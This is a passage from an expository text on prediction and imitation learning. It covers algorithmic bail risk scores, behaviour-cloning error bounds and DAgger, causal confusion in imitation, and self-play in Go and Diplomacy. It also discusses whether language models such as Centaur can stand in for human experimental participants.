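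Defenders reply that a court without an algorithm still has to decide about every defendant, and that the judge's own prediction may have most of the same flaws. Judges also learn from the defendants they chose to release, and a defendant may find a judge's private impression harder to contest than a printed score. Rejecting an algorithm for its errors is reasonable only if the alternative makes fewer or less harmful ones, which someone has to measure. The bail studies made this comparison, and most judges did worse than the algorithm.

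Algorithms predict better than people under some conditions but not others. Dressel and Farid gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports similar results from a repeat of the experiment, but algorithms did better than people on other data sets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the conditions without feedback are closer to their work. An accuracy of 65 per cent is still low for a decision about someone's liberty.

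The reply answers the complaints about accuracy better than it answers the others. Showing that judges predict badly doesn't give a defendant any way to challenge a score, and it doesn't establish that predicted risk is the right basis for the decision. There may also be an option besides the algorithm and the judge. Because text messages are cheap, the New York colleges could have reminded every student and achieved the whole gain, without spending months choosing which half to remind. Prediction matters most when help is scarce or when the action seriously harms people who don't need it, as detention does.

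The two sides agree on more than the title of the critique suggests. Its four authors also contributed to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which notes that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. It argues that introducing such a system changes how an institution acts, so researchers should evaluate it as they would any other policy change. For bail, that would mean comparing outcomes for defendants in courts that use the tool with outcomes in similar courts that do not, and counting jobs lost and crimes committed as well as missed appearances.

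## Studies of why copies of human behaviour go wrong

The models in the previous section predicted outcomes, and someone then decided how to act on the predictions. A developer can instead use behaviour cloning to train a model to act as a skilled person would. Each label is the action the person took in a recorded situation. The transformer in Lampinen's study learned to experiment this way. Cloning needs no measure of success and no trial and error. Developers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and language models. Fine-tuning a language model on written answers is behaviour cloning in which each token is an action.

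A clone's own mistakes can cause a distribution shift. When a cloned driver steers slightly too far left, it moves the car, which changes what it observes next. The recordings may contain few examples of how to steer back, because the human driver rarely drifted. By contrast, a spam filter that misjudges one message still receives the same messages afterwards.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a clone makes errors independently, with a 1 per cent chance at each step. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it recovers from each error immediately, an average of one step in the 100 goes wrong. If it can never recover, every step after the first error also goes wrong, and the average rises to more than a third of the steps.

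In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate a worst-case bound that two of them had proved earlier. The task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the average chance per step that the clone would choose a different action from the expert along the expert's own path.

Until its first error, the clone stays on the expert's path, where ε accurately measures its error rate. The chance that it ever leaves the path is at most the sum of ε over all T steps, or εT. After leaving, it may be in situations that no recording covers, so in the worst case it incurs the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The extra cost is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

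Some tasks reach this limit. If ε is 0.1 per cent over 100 steps, all of the error could fall on the first step, which would then be wrong 10 per cent of the time. If a wrong first step spoils all 100 steps, the average is 10 bad steps, which equals εT². If the errors are spread evenly and each one spoils every step from then on, the average is 4.9 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad steps.

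Ross and colleagues reduce the damage with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer first trains a clone on recordings of an expert performing the task. The clone then performs the task while the expert states what he would have done in each situation it reaches. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new clone on everything, and repeats the cycle. If one clone drifts left, the next is therefore trained on examples of how to steer back.

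The bound for DAgger depends on u, the most that one error can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the clone controls the first few steps and the expert the rest, the handover can be moved one step later at a time until the clone controls all T steps. Each move adds at most u, and only if the clone chooses differently from the expert at that step. The total extra loss is therefore at most uεT, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the clone itself reaches. With ε at 0.1 per cent, T at 100 and u at 3, the limit is 0.3, compared with 10 for plain cloning.

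The bound improves only if the expert can recover from mistakes. A good driver on a road with a wide verge corrects a small swerve within a few steps, so u is small. If the road runs along a cliff, one swerve can ruin the rest of the journey, so u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than before. The ε in this bound may also be larger than the one on the expert's path, because the clone has to learn the right action in a wider range of situations.

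DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game, where the expert was a human, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. It is harder to use outside a simulator, because the expert has to label situations without being in control, and few people would let a partly trained clone drive on a public road to record its mistakes.

### When recordings alone are enough

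The older bound holds the clone's error rate fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead held the number of recorded performances fixed, and found that a longer task need not require more of them.

In a simplified version of the argument, training is a search through candidate rules for driving. Suppose one candidate would depart from the expert's driving at some point on 5 per cent of journeys. The chance that it matches the expert on all 400 recorded journeys is 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 800 million. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them matches on all 400 is about 0.1 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on the length of a journey. A clone that departs from the expert on at most 5 per cent of journeys loses, on average, at most 5 per cent of the largest possible reward for a journey.

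The older argument multiplied two worst cases that can't occur together. If each bad journey contains a single fatal error, the error rate per step is very low on long journeys. For that rate to stay high, the errors must be concentrated in a few journeys, each of which can be ruined only once. Foster and colleagues count journeys instead of steps, so they count length only once.

Their strongest result has several conditions. The set of candidate rules must include the expert's own rule. The clone must use one rule throughout, because learning a separate rule for each step makes the number of candidates grow with the length of the task. Training must use the logarithmic loss. The total reward must also have a limit that doesn't depend on length, as when a solution to a maths problem is either right or wrong. If every step can earn a reward, the reward lost by the clone grows in proportion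 to length, which still matches DAgger. If the expert also chooses partly at random, growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable.

Under these general assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of consulting the expert during training can do better in the worst case. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game matched the theory: the clone fell no further behind the expert on longer tasks. But those experts were trained programs, which are probably easier for a network to represent than a person would be. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections from an expert often help in practice, and conclude that existing theory is not detailed enough to explain why.

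The requirement that the candidates include the expert's rule is hard to meet even when every demonstration is correct. A maths question can have millions of correct answers that differ in method, wording and punctuation. A clone has to model the teacher's style to reproduce how often that teacher would write each answer, although a user needs only one correct answer. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that the usual training loss can fail when the teacher's style is complicated, even if the definition of a correct answer is simple. Their alternative method searches over possible definitions of correctness and doesn't try to match the teacher's style.

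### Experts who make mistakes

Human experts also make mistakes, and a long demonstration gives them many chances to do so. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a clone that learns only from noisy demonstrations but is meant to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. At each step, the recorded action comes from the expert with probability 1 − η and from a noise source with probability η.

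The number of recordings a clone needs can provably grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose each step of a demonstration has a 20 per cent chance of a slip, and one slip makes the rest of the demonstration useless. Then only about one in a thousand 31-step demonstrations is free of slips, and about one in a million 62-step demonstrations, so the recordings contain almost no examples of the correct final steps.

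Feedback on the clone's own attempts avoids this shortage. A clone that has learned the early steps can carry them out without adding noise, reach the 31st step by the correct route, and ask the expert what to do there. The expert's answer is right at least 80 per cent of the time, so the clone can identify the best action from a modest number of answers. In this setting, the number of attempts needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, and it need not grow at all if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

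Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate sums. With an error-free expert, most methods worked and plain cloning learned fastest. With 20 per cent noise, cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. The standard form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token, also learned nothing. A variant in which the student always wrote its most probable token, and so added no randomness of its own, reached perfect accuracy.

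They also used a language model with a billion weights to teach one with 270 million to solve mathematical word problems. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and the teacher solved about 60 per cent of the problems at an ordinary temperature and none at a very high one. Only one version of the new method learned anything from the high-temperature teacher. A high temperature makes token probabilities more equal but leaves their order unchanged, which may explain how a teacher whose answers were always wrong could still give useful scores. With the ordinary-temperature teacher, every method that gave feedback on the student's own answers clearly beat cloning. Noise is not the only possible explanation for that result, because the student was much smaller than the teacher and may have been unable to represent it.

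The proofs also hold only for certain kinds of expert mistakes. If nobody knows how the noise works, the expert must have one correct action in each situation, and his errors must not outweigh it. If his errors in a situation are all the same, he must make that error less than half the time. A bad habit he follows nearly every time violates this condition, because nothing in the answers the clone learns from then distinguishes the habit from his skill.

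### Demonstrators who follow a plan

A person reaching for a cup usually chooses a grip and a path before moving. An observer who sees only the position of the hand cannot tell which plan the person is following. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated robot tasks to study demonstrations of this kind. Their programmed demonstrators move smoothly along randomly chosen paths and sometimes make mistakes and recover. Because the programs can produce practically unlimited demonstrations, the researchers could check whether a failure was due to a shortage of data.

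Clones that chose one action at a time from the current situation failed almost completely on two tasks, even with unlimited data. Clones that chose 25 actions at once did much better. Compounding errors could explain this, because a clone that decides less often has fewer chances to go wrong. However, a clone that chose a new action at every step, using an observation up to nine steps old, also performed well. When Park and Levine had the demonstrator replan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of clone narrowed but did not close. They conclude that compounding errors and hidden plans may both contribute.

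A clone whose only input is the current observation cannot represent an expert who follows a plan made earlier. The expert's rule is then not among the candidate rules, so the guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not apply, and more recordings of the same kind don't fix the mismatch.

Park and Levine also found that success could keep rising while the clone's loss on new demonstrations increased. On two tasks, clones trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly better than clones trained on several times as many from the same source, and making the network four times larger did not reverse this. Park and Levine have no definite explanation, but one possible reason is that a clone that closely retraces a recorded movement stays in situations the recordings cover.

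Rescaling the inputs, which leaves the information in them unchanged, also greatly affected success but barely changed the loss. The collector's mushroom model was similarly sensitive when she recoded gill colour. In the robot experiments, the clone's success was more closely related to its errors in situations it reached by itself than to its errors on demonstrations. These experiments used simulated robots and programmed demonstrators, mostly with two random starts per setting, so they need repeating with people.

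The table compares the conditions behind the theoretical results.

| Result | Assumption about the expert | Whose actions lead to the training situations | Effect of a longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older bound | None, but the clone's error rate per step is fixed | Expert's | Extra cost up to εT² |
| DAgger | Can recover from one error at cost u | Clone's | Extra cost up to uεT |
| Cloning, Foster and colleagues | Consistent, and among the candidate rules | Expert's | None if total reward is limited |
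| Cloning, Sriraman and colleagues | Makes random slips | Expert's | Recordings needed can grow exponentially |
| Feedback, Sriraman and colleagues | Makes random slips | Clone's | Polynomial growth at most |

Recordings of an expert can therefore be enough to train a clone when the expert is consistent and the model can represent the expert's behaviour. Feedback on the clone's own actions becomes more valuable when the expert makes mistakes or the model can only roughly represent that behaviour.

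### Copying the wrong cause

A clone can predict the recorded actions accurately and still have learned the wrong reason for them. The standard study of this problem is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). In a well-known example from the paper, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, as described in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

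Some invented numbers show why a test on recorded drives would miss the fault. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, including ten spells of braking that last 20 moments each. A clone that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when a spell starts or ends, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. Another clone responds to the road and is right 95 per cent of the time. The first clone scores higher, but when it drives the car itself, it starts with the brake off, detects no light, and never brakes.

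De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the clone's input in several simulated control tasks. In Atari games, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The clones performed worse with this extra information than without it. The paper also presents driving results from Wang and co-authors, who trained clones on overhead views of the road with or without a record of the car's recent positions. The clones with the record were better at predicting the actions in unseen demonstrations, but drove much worse. A network can infer from the recent positions what the driver has just been doing, and then continue doing it.

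More recordings of the same kind don't remove the shortcut, because the driver's successive actions are just as closely related in the new recordings. In Park and Levine's robot tasks, clones that could see recent history fitted the demonstrations better but often succeeded less, even with unlimited data. Park and Levine suggest that these clones may have copied the previous action. Alternatively, a longer input may offer more ways for a situation to look unfamiliar. Their experiment does not show which explanation is right.

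Hiding the past from the clone is a crude solution, since a driver needs past observations to judge how fast other cars are moving. De Haan and colleagues instead train a clone that can operate under many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then test these assumptions in the environment to see which works. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids these trials by assuming that the previous action is the misleading input. That makes the method simpler and lets it learn from recordings alone, but it would not protect a clone from other misleading inputs.

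The same problem can affect systems that learn what people want from their choices between alternatives. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study of three robot tasks in which models of human preferences learned the wrong causes even when trained on many comparisons.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

In the brake-light example, the clone could have used the view of the road as an input. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder, because it influences both the braking and the light. If only the expert can see the hazard, choosing better inputs can't give the clone that information.

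In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues (2021) analyse a simple case in which a box holds either a prize or a frog. An equivalent version has two doors with a prize behind one. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right door. Each door hides the prize half the time, so a clone that does not know where the prize is learns to choose left and right equally often.

Suppose the clone happens to choose left. In the recordings, every choice of the left door went with a prize on the left. If the clone treats its own choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

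P(prize left | chose left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The clone is now certain of winning, although its real chance is 50 per cent. The calculation is correct for the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The clone's choice depended on nothing but chance, so it should count as an intervention:

P(prize left | do(choose left)) = P(prize left) = 0.5

False certainty can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and for a price of 1 the clone can look behind its door and switch if necessary. On average, looking first brings 9 and opening the door at once brings 5, but a clone that is certain of winning will not pay to look.

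The error can also compound. Suppose the expert chose the correct door 90 per cent of the time, with each choice independent. A clone that treated its own choices as evidence would be 90 per cent confident in the left door after choosing it once. If it chose left three times without opening a door, its confidence would rise to 99.9 per cent.

The same could happen in the hospital where doctors preferred to treat sturdy patients. If a clone recommended treatment for a severe patient and then used its own recommendation as evidence about her, its estimate of the chance that she was sturdy would rise from 56 per cent (the share among all severe patients) to 60 per cent (the share among those treated), even though the recommendation added no information about her.

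To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose that the model update on its observations but not on its own actions. They write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." If the clone opens the left door and finds a frog, it should conclude that the prize is on the right. This correction removes the clone's false certainty but doesn't give it the expert's knowledge, so it still has only an even chance of finding the prize on its first attempt.

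The correction is hard to apply to a trained clone because its training text or recordings contain the expert's past actions. Those actions were evidence of what the expert knew, so the clone has learned to rely on them. Bo and Ghassami (2026) note in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* that methods which treat a clone's actions as interventions during training need an expert to give feedback while the clone acts. DAgger needs the same kind of access to an expert, for a different reason.

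### What causal methods need to know

Recent methods are meant to correct for hidden factors using recordings of the expert, but each also needs information that the recordings do not contain. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, July 2026) proposes methods that require a causal diagram, a chart showing which variables influence which, including where hidden factors act.

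One task is to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert can see which way the robot is facing, but the clone has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns, partly because of the wind, so a plain clone learns to steer by it. When the wind changes, the clone turns into walls. A rule applied to the causal diagram selects the inputs that are safe to use, such as position and joint angles, and leaves out the compass. In a second set of tasks, a simulated humanoid with a misleading vibration sensor crosses a maze during earth tremors.

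The table gives success rates after the hidden conditions changed. Causal cloning is behaviour cloning on the selected inputs. Causal SQIL uses the same inputs but adds reinforcement learning in the environment, with a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded moves and 0 for the learner's own.

| Task | Expert | Plain cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
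| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Choosing the right inputs did not stop errors from accumulating. Causal cloning achieved 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in the medium maze with the four-legged robot, but only 71 per cent in the large maze and 31 per cent in the medium maze with the humanoid, which was a longer task. Tagor and colleagues saw it drift off the expert's route and fail to return. Practice in the environment helped on all three tasks. The results for the large maze with the humanoid show little, because the expert rarely succeeded and the differences are within the margin of error.

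As long as the wind stayed the same, three other methods that used the compass did about as well as their causal versions, and sometimes better. A developer who tested them only under the original conditions would have had no reason to drop the compass. Tagor and colleagues knew the correct diagram because they had designed these environments. In a real hospital or on a real road, someone would have to draw the diagram from outside knowledge, and a mistake could lead the method to keep a misleading input or discard a useful one.

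Bo and Ghassami, whose paper appeared in January 2026, require two imperfect clues to the hidden factor. For example, a driver can feel road grip, but a clone can't observe it directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of roads are icy, but drivers slow down on ice, so only 10 per cent of the fast driving in the recordings was on ice. Drivers going fast brake early on ice and keep going on dry roads. A clone that observes only speed learns to keep going, because drivers did so in 90 per cent of the fast moments. But it can't detect ice and slow down for it, so 60 per cent of its own fast driving will be on ice.

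Their method, CausIL, therefore estimates the action that the expert would take most often if someone set the speed from outside. In this example, that action is to brake early. The method uses the previous recorded situation as one clue to the grip and a noisy measurement, such as wheel slip, as the other. Both must carry enough information to distinguish the possible levels of grip. Every speed must be possible at every level of grip, and the measurement must have no connection with the speed except through the grip. Even then, the clone learns only the best single response to each speed and doesn't learn to respond to ice as the driver does.

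Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on intensive-care records with real vital signs. The records did not include the doctors' decisions, so the researchers simulated them with a rule that also used the patient's earlier blood lactate level, which they hid from the clone. A clone that relied on a noisy version of this level did much worse when they changed the noise, while CausIL stayed stable. Since the decisions were simulated, the test does not show that real doctors' choices meet the method's conditions.

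Other methods in their comparison use an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects what the expert sees but has no connection with the hidden factor. Methods based on a diagram, a pair of clues or an instrument all require some assumptions about a factor that nobody recorded, so the recordings alone can't confirm those assumptions.

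## Whether imitators can surpass or stand in for people

A perfect imitator would be exactly as good as the person it copied and would make the same mistakes. That isn't good enough for a developer who wants the strongest possible Go program. But a psychologist who wants to simulate volunteers needs those mistakes, in the right proportions.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, started from behaviour cloning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games until it predicted the player's next move 57 per cent of the time. The developers then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The improved network beat the original clone in more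 than 80 per cent of their games, and the full program added search.

AlphaGo Zero, its successor, used no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains how it generated its own labels. The network suggests moves, and a search examines where they lead and picks a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better labels. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

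The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played Go less well, and the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

Go suits self-play unusually well because a program can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. Self-play also leaves its own gaps in a program's skill, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

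### Diplomacy and human conventions

Self-play works less well when success depends on cooperating with people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and an attack usually needs another player's support. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

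A program that has practised only with copies of itself may settle on conventions that people don't share, like a driver used to keeping left in a country where everyone keeps right. This risk doesn't arise in Go, because when two players compete and one's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that holds up against the best opponent does at least as well against any other.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore kept the clone and added search to it. Their method rewards a player for expected success and penalises it for departing from the clone. For a single decision with known values, the best compromise gives each move a a probability proportional to

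h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is the clone's probability for the move, Q(a) is the value that the search estimates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| Order | Clone's probability | Estimated value | Result with λ = 0.2 | Result with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 60% | 0.3 | 38% | 3% |
| Support a neighbour | 30% | 0.5 | 52% | 92% |
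| Attack | 10% | 0.4 | 10% | 4% |

When λ is very large, the method reproduces the clone, and when λ is close to zero, it always picks the order with the highest estimated value. In Diplomacy these values depend on what the other six players do, so the full method repeats the calculation for every player until the strategies settle.

In chess and Go, the clone combined with search played better than the clone alone and predicted human moves more accurately. A likely reason for the better predictions is that strong players look ahead, which a clone without search reproduces only in part. In no-press Diplomacy, the combination predicted people's moves as accurately as the clone and played much more strongly.

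*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to training. Its program, Diplodocus, learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the way people play. Two versions entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, and both scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games. Imitation made a strong player stronger in this case because choosing a good move required predicting accurately what people would do.

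### Chess clones that outplay their teachers

A clone can sometimes surpass the people it imitates without search or reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million weights to continue written records of chess games from Lichess. They trained three models, one on players rated up to 1000, one on players up to 1300 and one on players up to 1500. The models were not given the rules or a picture of the board, and a model forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

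The first two models reached a rating of about 1500 only at a low temperature, τ, which made them choose the most probable move almost every time. In the usual calculation, the program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the model chooses moves as often as the players in its data did.

Zhang and colleagues prove that at τ = 1, a perfect clone of several players can't beat the best of them in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. The clone then chooses as if it picked one of the players at random, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest.

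Lowering the temperature τ shifts the clone from averaging its teachers' choices towards picking the move they choose most often, as in a vote. Suppose each position has ten legal moves, one of them best. Three players each know the best move in a different third of positions and guess elsewhere, so each is right 40 per cent of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and always chooses it, while the other two each choose it one time in ten. The clone therefore gives the best move a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40 per cent, and each of the other nine about 6.7 per cent. At τ = 1 it plays with these probabilities, so it is right as often as each of its teachers. Setting τ = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which raises the best move's probability to 80 per cent. As τ approaches zero, that probability approaches 100 per cent.

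The gain depends on errors that differ from player to player. Suppose instead that three players each find the best move in 70 per cent of positions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them find it is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4 per cent.

If all three always fail in the same positions, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one player. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which every player falls for the same trap in 20 per cent of positions and makes mistakes independently in the rest.

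| Errors | One player | Majority of three | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 78% | nearly 100% |
| Same trap in 20% of positions | 70% | 77% | nearly 80% |
| Always the same | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Adding voters cancels out independent errors but not shared ones. If most players share a misconception, a model trained to imitate them and sampled at a low temperature will make the resulting error more often than they do.

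The third model did not surpass the 1500 rating limit of its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players blunder in many different ways, while players near 1500 make more similar choices. In positions common enough to compare, moves in the 1500 data did vary less than those in the other two sets. Three data sets are limited evidence for this explanation, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of voting.

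For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only 2.15 percentage points, though it rose by more than 5 in some positions. Avoiding a few blunders could account for much of the improvement. The size of the rating gain is less certain, because the models' ratings come from games against Stockfish, while the ratings of the people in the data come mostly from games against one another. Ruoss's chess transformer had very different ratings against engines and against people.

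Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and do not claim that their models found ideas the players could not have found. AlphaGo Zero's search could discover a good move that no person in any data set had played, whereas a vote can only select a move that somebody proposes.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

A model that stands in for a volunteer in an experiment needs to reproduce human errors. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to predict what people do in psychology experiments, including their mistakes. Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on written transcripts of 160 experiments in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. It predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did, and in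 nearly every experiment it also did better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for that experiment. It also predicted choices in some experiments whose story or structure had been changed from the version in the training data.

Namazova and colleagues (2025) object, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, that predicting a participant differs from simulating one. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes that person's real choices so far, whereas when it simulates a participant, the earlier choices are its own. They found that Centaur predicted choices accurately but that its simulated behaviour departed systematically from human data.

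The cloned driver that repeated the last recorded action scored well on the recordings but never braked when it drove the car itself. Likewise, Centaur could score highly at predicting people's next choices and still behave unlike them when it completes a session on its own.

### Requesting 11 to 20 shekels

A small game offers a sharper comparison, because each player's best choice depends on how the other reasons. In the 11–20 money-request game, which the economists Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

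Asking for 20 is safe. If the other player asks for 20, 19 is best, since it brings 39. If the other player reasons this way and asks for 19, 18 is best, and so on. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), which also tests language models on this game, counts steps of reasoning down from 20 in the same way, so a request for 17 counts as three steps.

Game theory predicts an equilibrium, a mixture of requests in which nobody can gain by changing strategy. A request of n brings n for certain plus, on average, 20 times the chance that the other player asks for n + 1. For 19 to be worth as much as the safe 20, the chance of meeting a 20 must be 1/20, or 5 per cent. For 18 to be worth 20, the chance of meeting a 19 must be 10 per cent. The same calculation gives chances of 15, 20 and 25 per cent for requests of 18, 17 and 16, which leaves 25 per cent for 15. The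 table compares this mixture with the answers of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 participants. The last row, calculated from those answers, gives the average payoff of each request against such people.

| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 11 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| People | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 6% | 1% | 13% |
| Average payoff against these people | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 16.2 | 14.2 or less |

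In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight language models each play the game in 1,000 separate sessions. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, some with almost no variation. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with answers more scattered than people's. Every model's distribution differed significantly from the human one, and newer or larger models were not consistently closer to it.

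This kind of error would mislead anyone who used the models to plan for real opponents. If simulated players always ask for 19, the best request seems to be 18, with a payoff of 38. Against Arad and Rubinstein's participants, 18 would have earned an average of 20.4, and 17 would have earned 23.

The models also responded to changes in the rules differently from people. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People then chose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. In a second variant, every request below 20 costs the same three shekels. People's answers changed little, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed considerably. Rewording the prompt or translating it into Chinese could also change a model's answers, even when the rules stayed the same.

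Earlier tests may have been more encouraging because the models already knew the game. Those tests used the better-known beauty contest game, in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, and found that language models reasoned at least as deeply as people. Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the instructions of both games. The models succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts for the beauty contest and almost never for the money-request game. Some of the models' explanations for their requests also got the rule backwards, giving the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel more.

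When given examples of human answers, the models mostly copied them. Gao and colleagues produced only one distribution of answers that they could not distinguish statistically from the human one, and they did so by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a reconstruction of the same 108 human answers. Centaur's answers varied but still did not match people's, even though it had been trained on many experiments.

These results concern models from early 2024 and Centaur's first release, so they don't show how current models would answer. A request for 20 doesn't prove shallow thinking either, since a cautious player might prefer a guaranteed payoff. A thousand sessions with one model are more like a thousand interviews with one person than a survey of a thousand people.

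Manning and Horton (2025) addressed this last problem in *General Social Agents* by building a mixed population. They gave copies of GPT-4o different instructions about how many steps ahead to reason, and chose the mixture whose answers best fitted Arad and Rubinstein's data. They then tested the mixture on variants of the game they had not used for fitting.

The second step guards against instructions that only describe the data. Suppose people who divide $20 with a stranger give away between $6 and $9. An agent told to pick a number from 6 to 9 matches this range, but its choice makes no sense when the sum is $5, whereas an agent told to be self-interested but fair can adapt. Splitting the $20 data into training and test sets would not distinguish these agents, because both would fit the test set. In the money-request game, instructions based on personality types or historical figures sometimes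 matched people in one variant but failed in others.

On four new games with new participants, the fitted mixture reduced prediction error by 53 to 73 per cent compared with GPT-4o without special instructions. Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 games by varying the payoffs and rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, their agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium.

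The researchers drew the games at random, so the result holds for the whole collection of 883,320, within a known margin of error. It doesn't extend to other kinds of games, or to how people play after practice, since the experiment measured only first attempts. The improvement also came from a theory of human reasoning that the researchers supplied. GPT-4o had learned enough from text to apply the theory to new rules, but imitating text alone had not made it behave like the participants.

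### Copying someone who is still learning

All these tests compare a model with people at one moment, but people also change as they learn. Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, argued in March 2026 that a model with fixed weights can't copy this process.

Byrnes gives the example of a network that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and reward. An imitator trains on that network's play as it progresses from random moves to skilled play over a million steps. The developers then freeze the imitator's weights. If the original network kept learning, it might discover strategies it had never used before. Byrnes expects that the imitator would not, because it can only reproduce the kind of play it was trained on.

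The original network improves because each step changes its weights and later changes build on earlier ones. The frozen imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only the temporary numbers it computes while running. With unlimited computing power, an imitator could search through all programs and find the learning procedure, but a real transformer is restricted to what its layers can compute. Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a well-known subject. He doubts that it can imitate someone who spends years building a subject that is absent from the training text.

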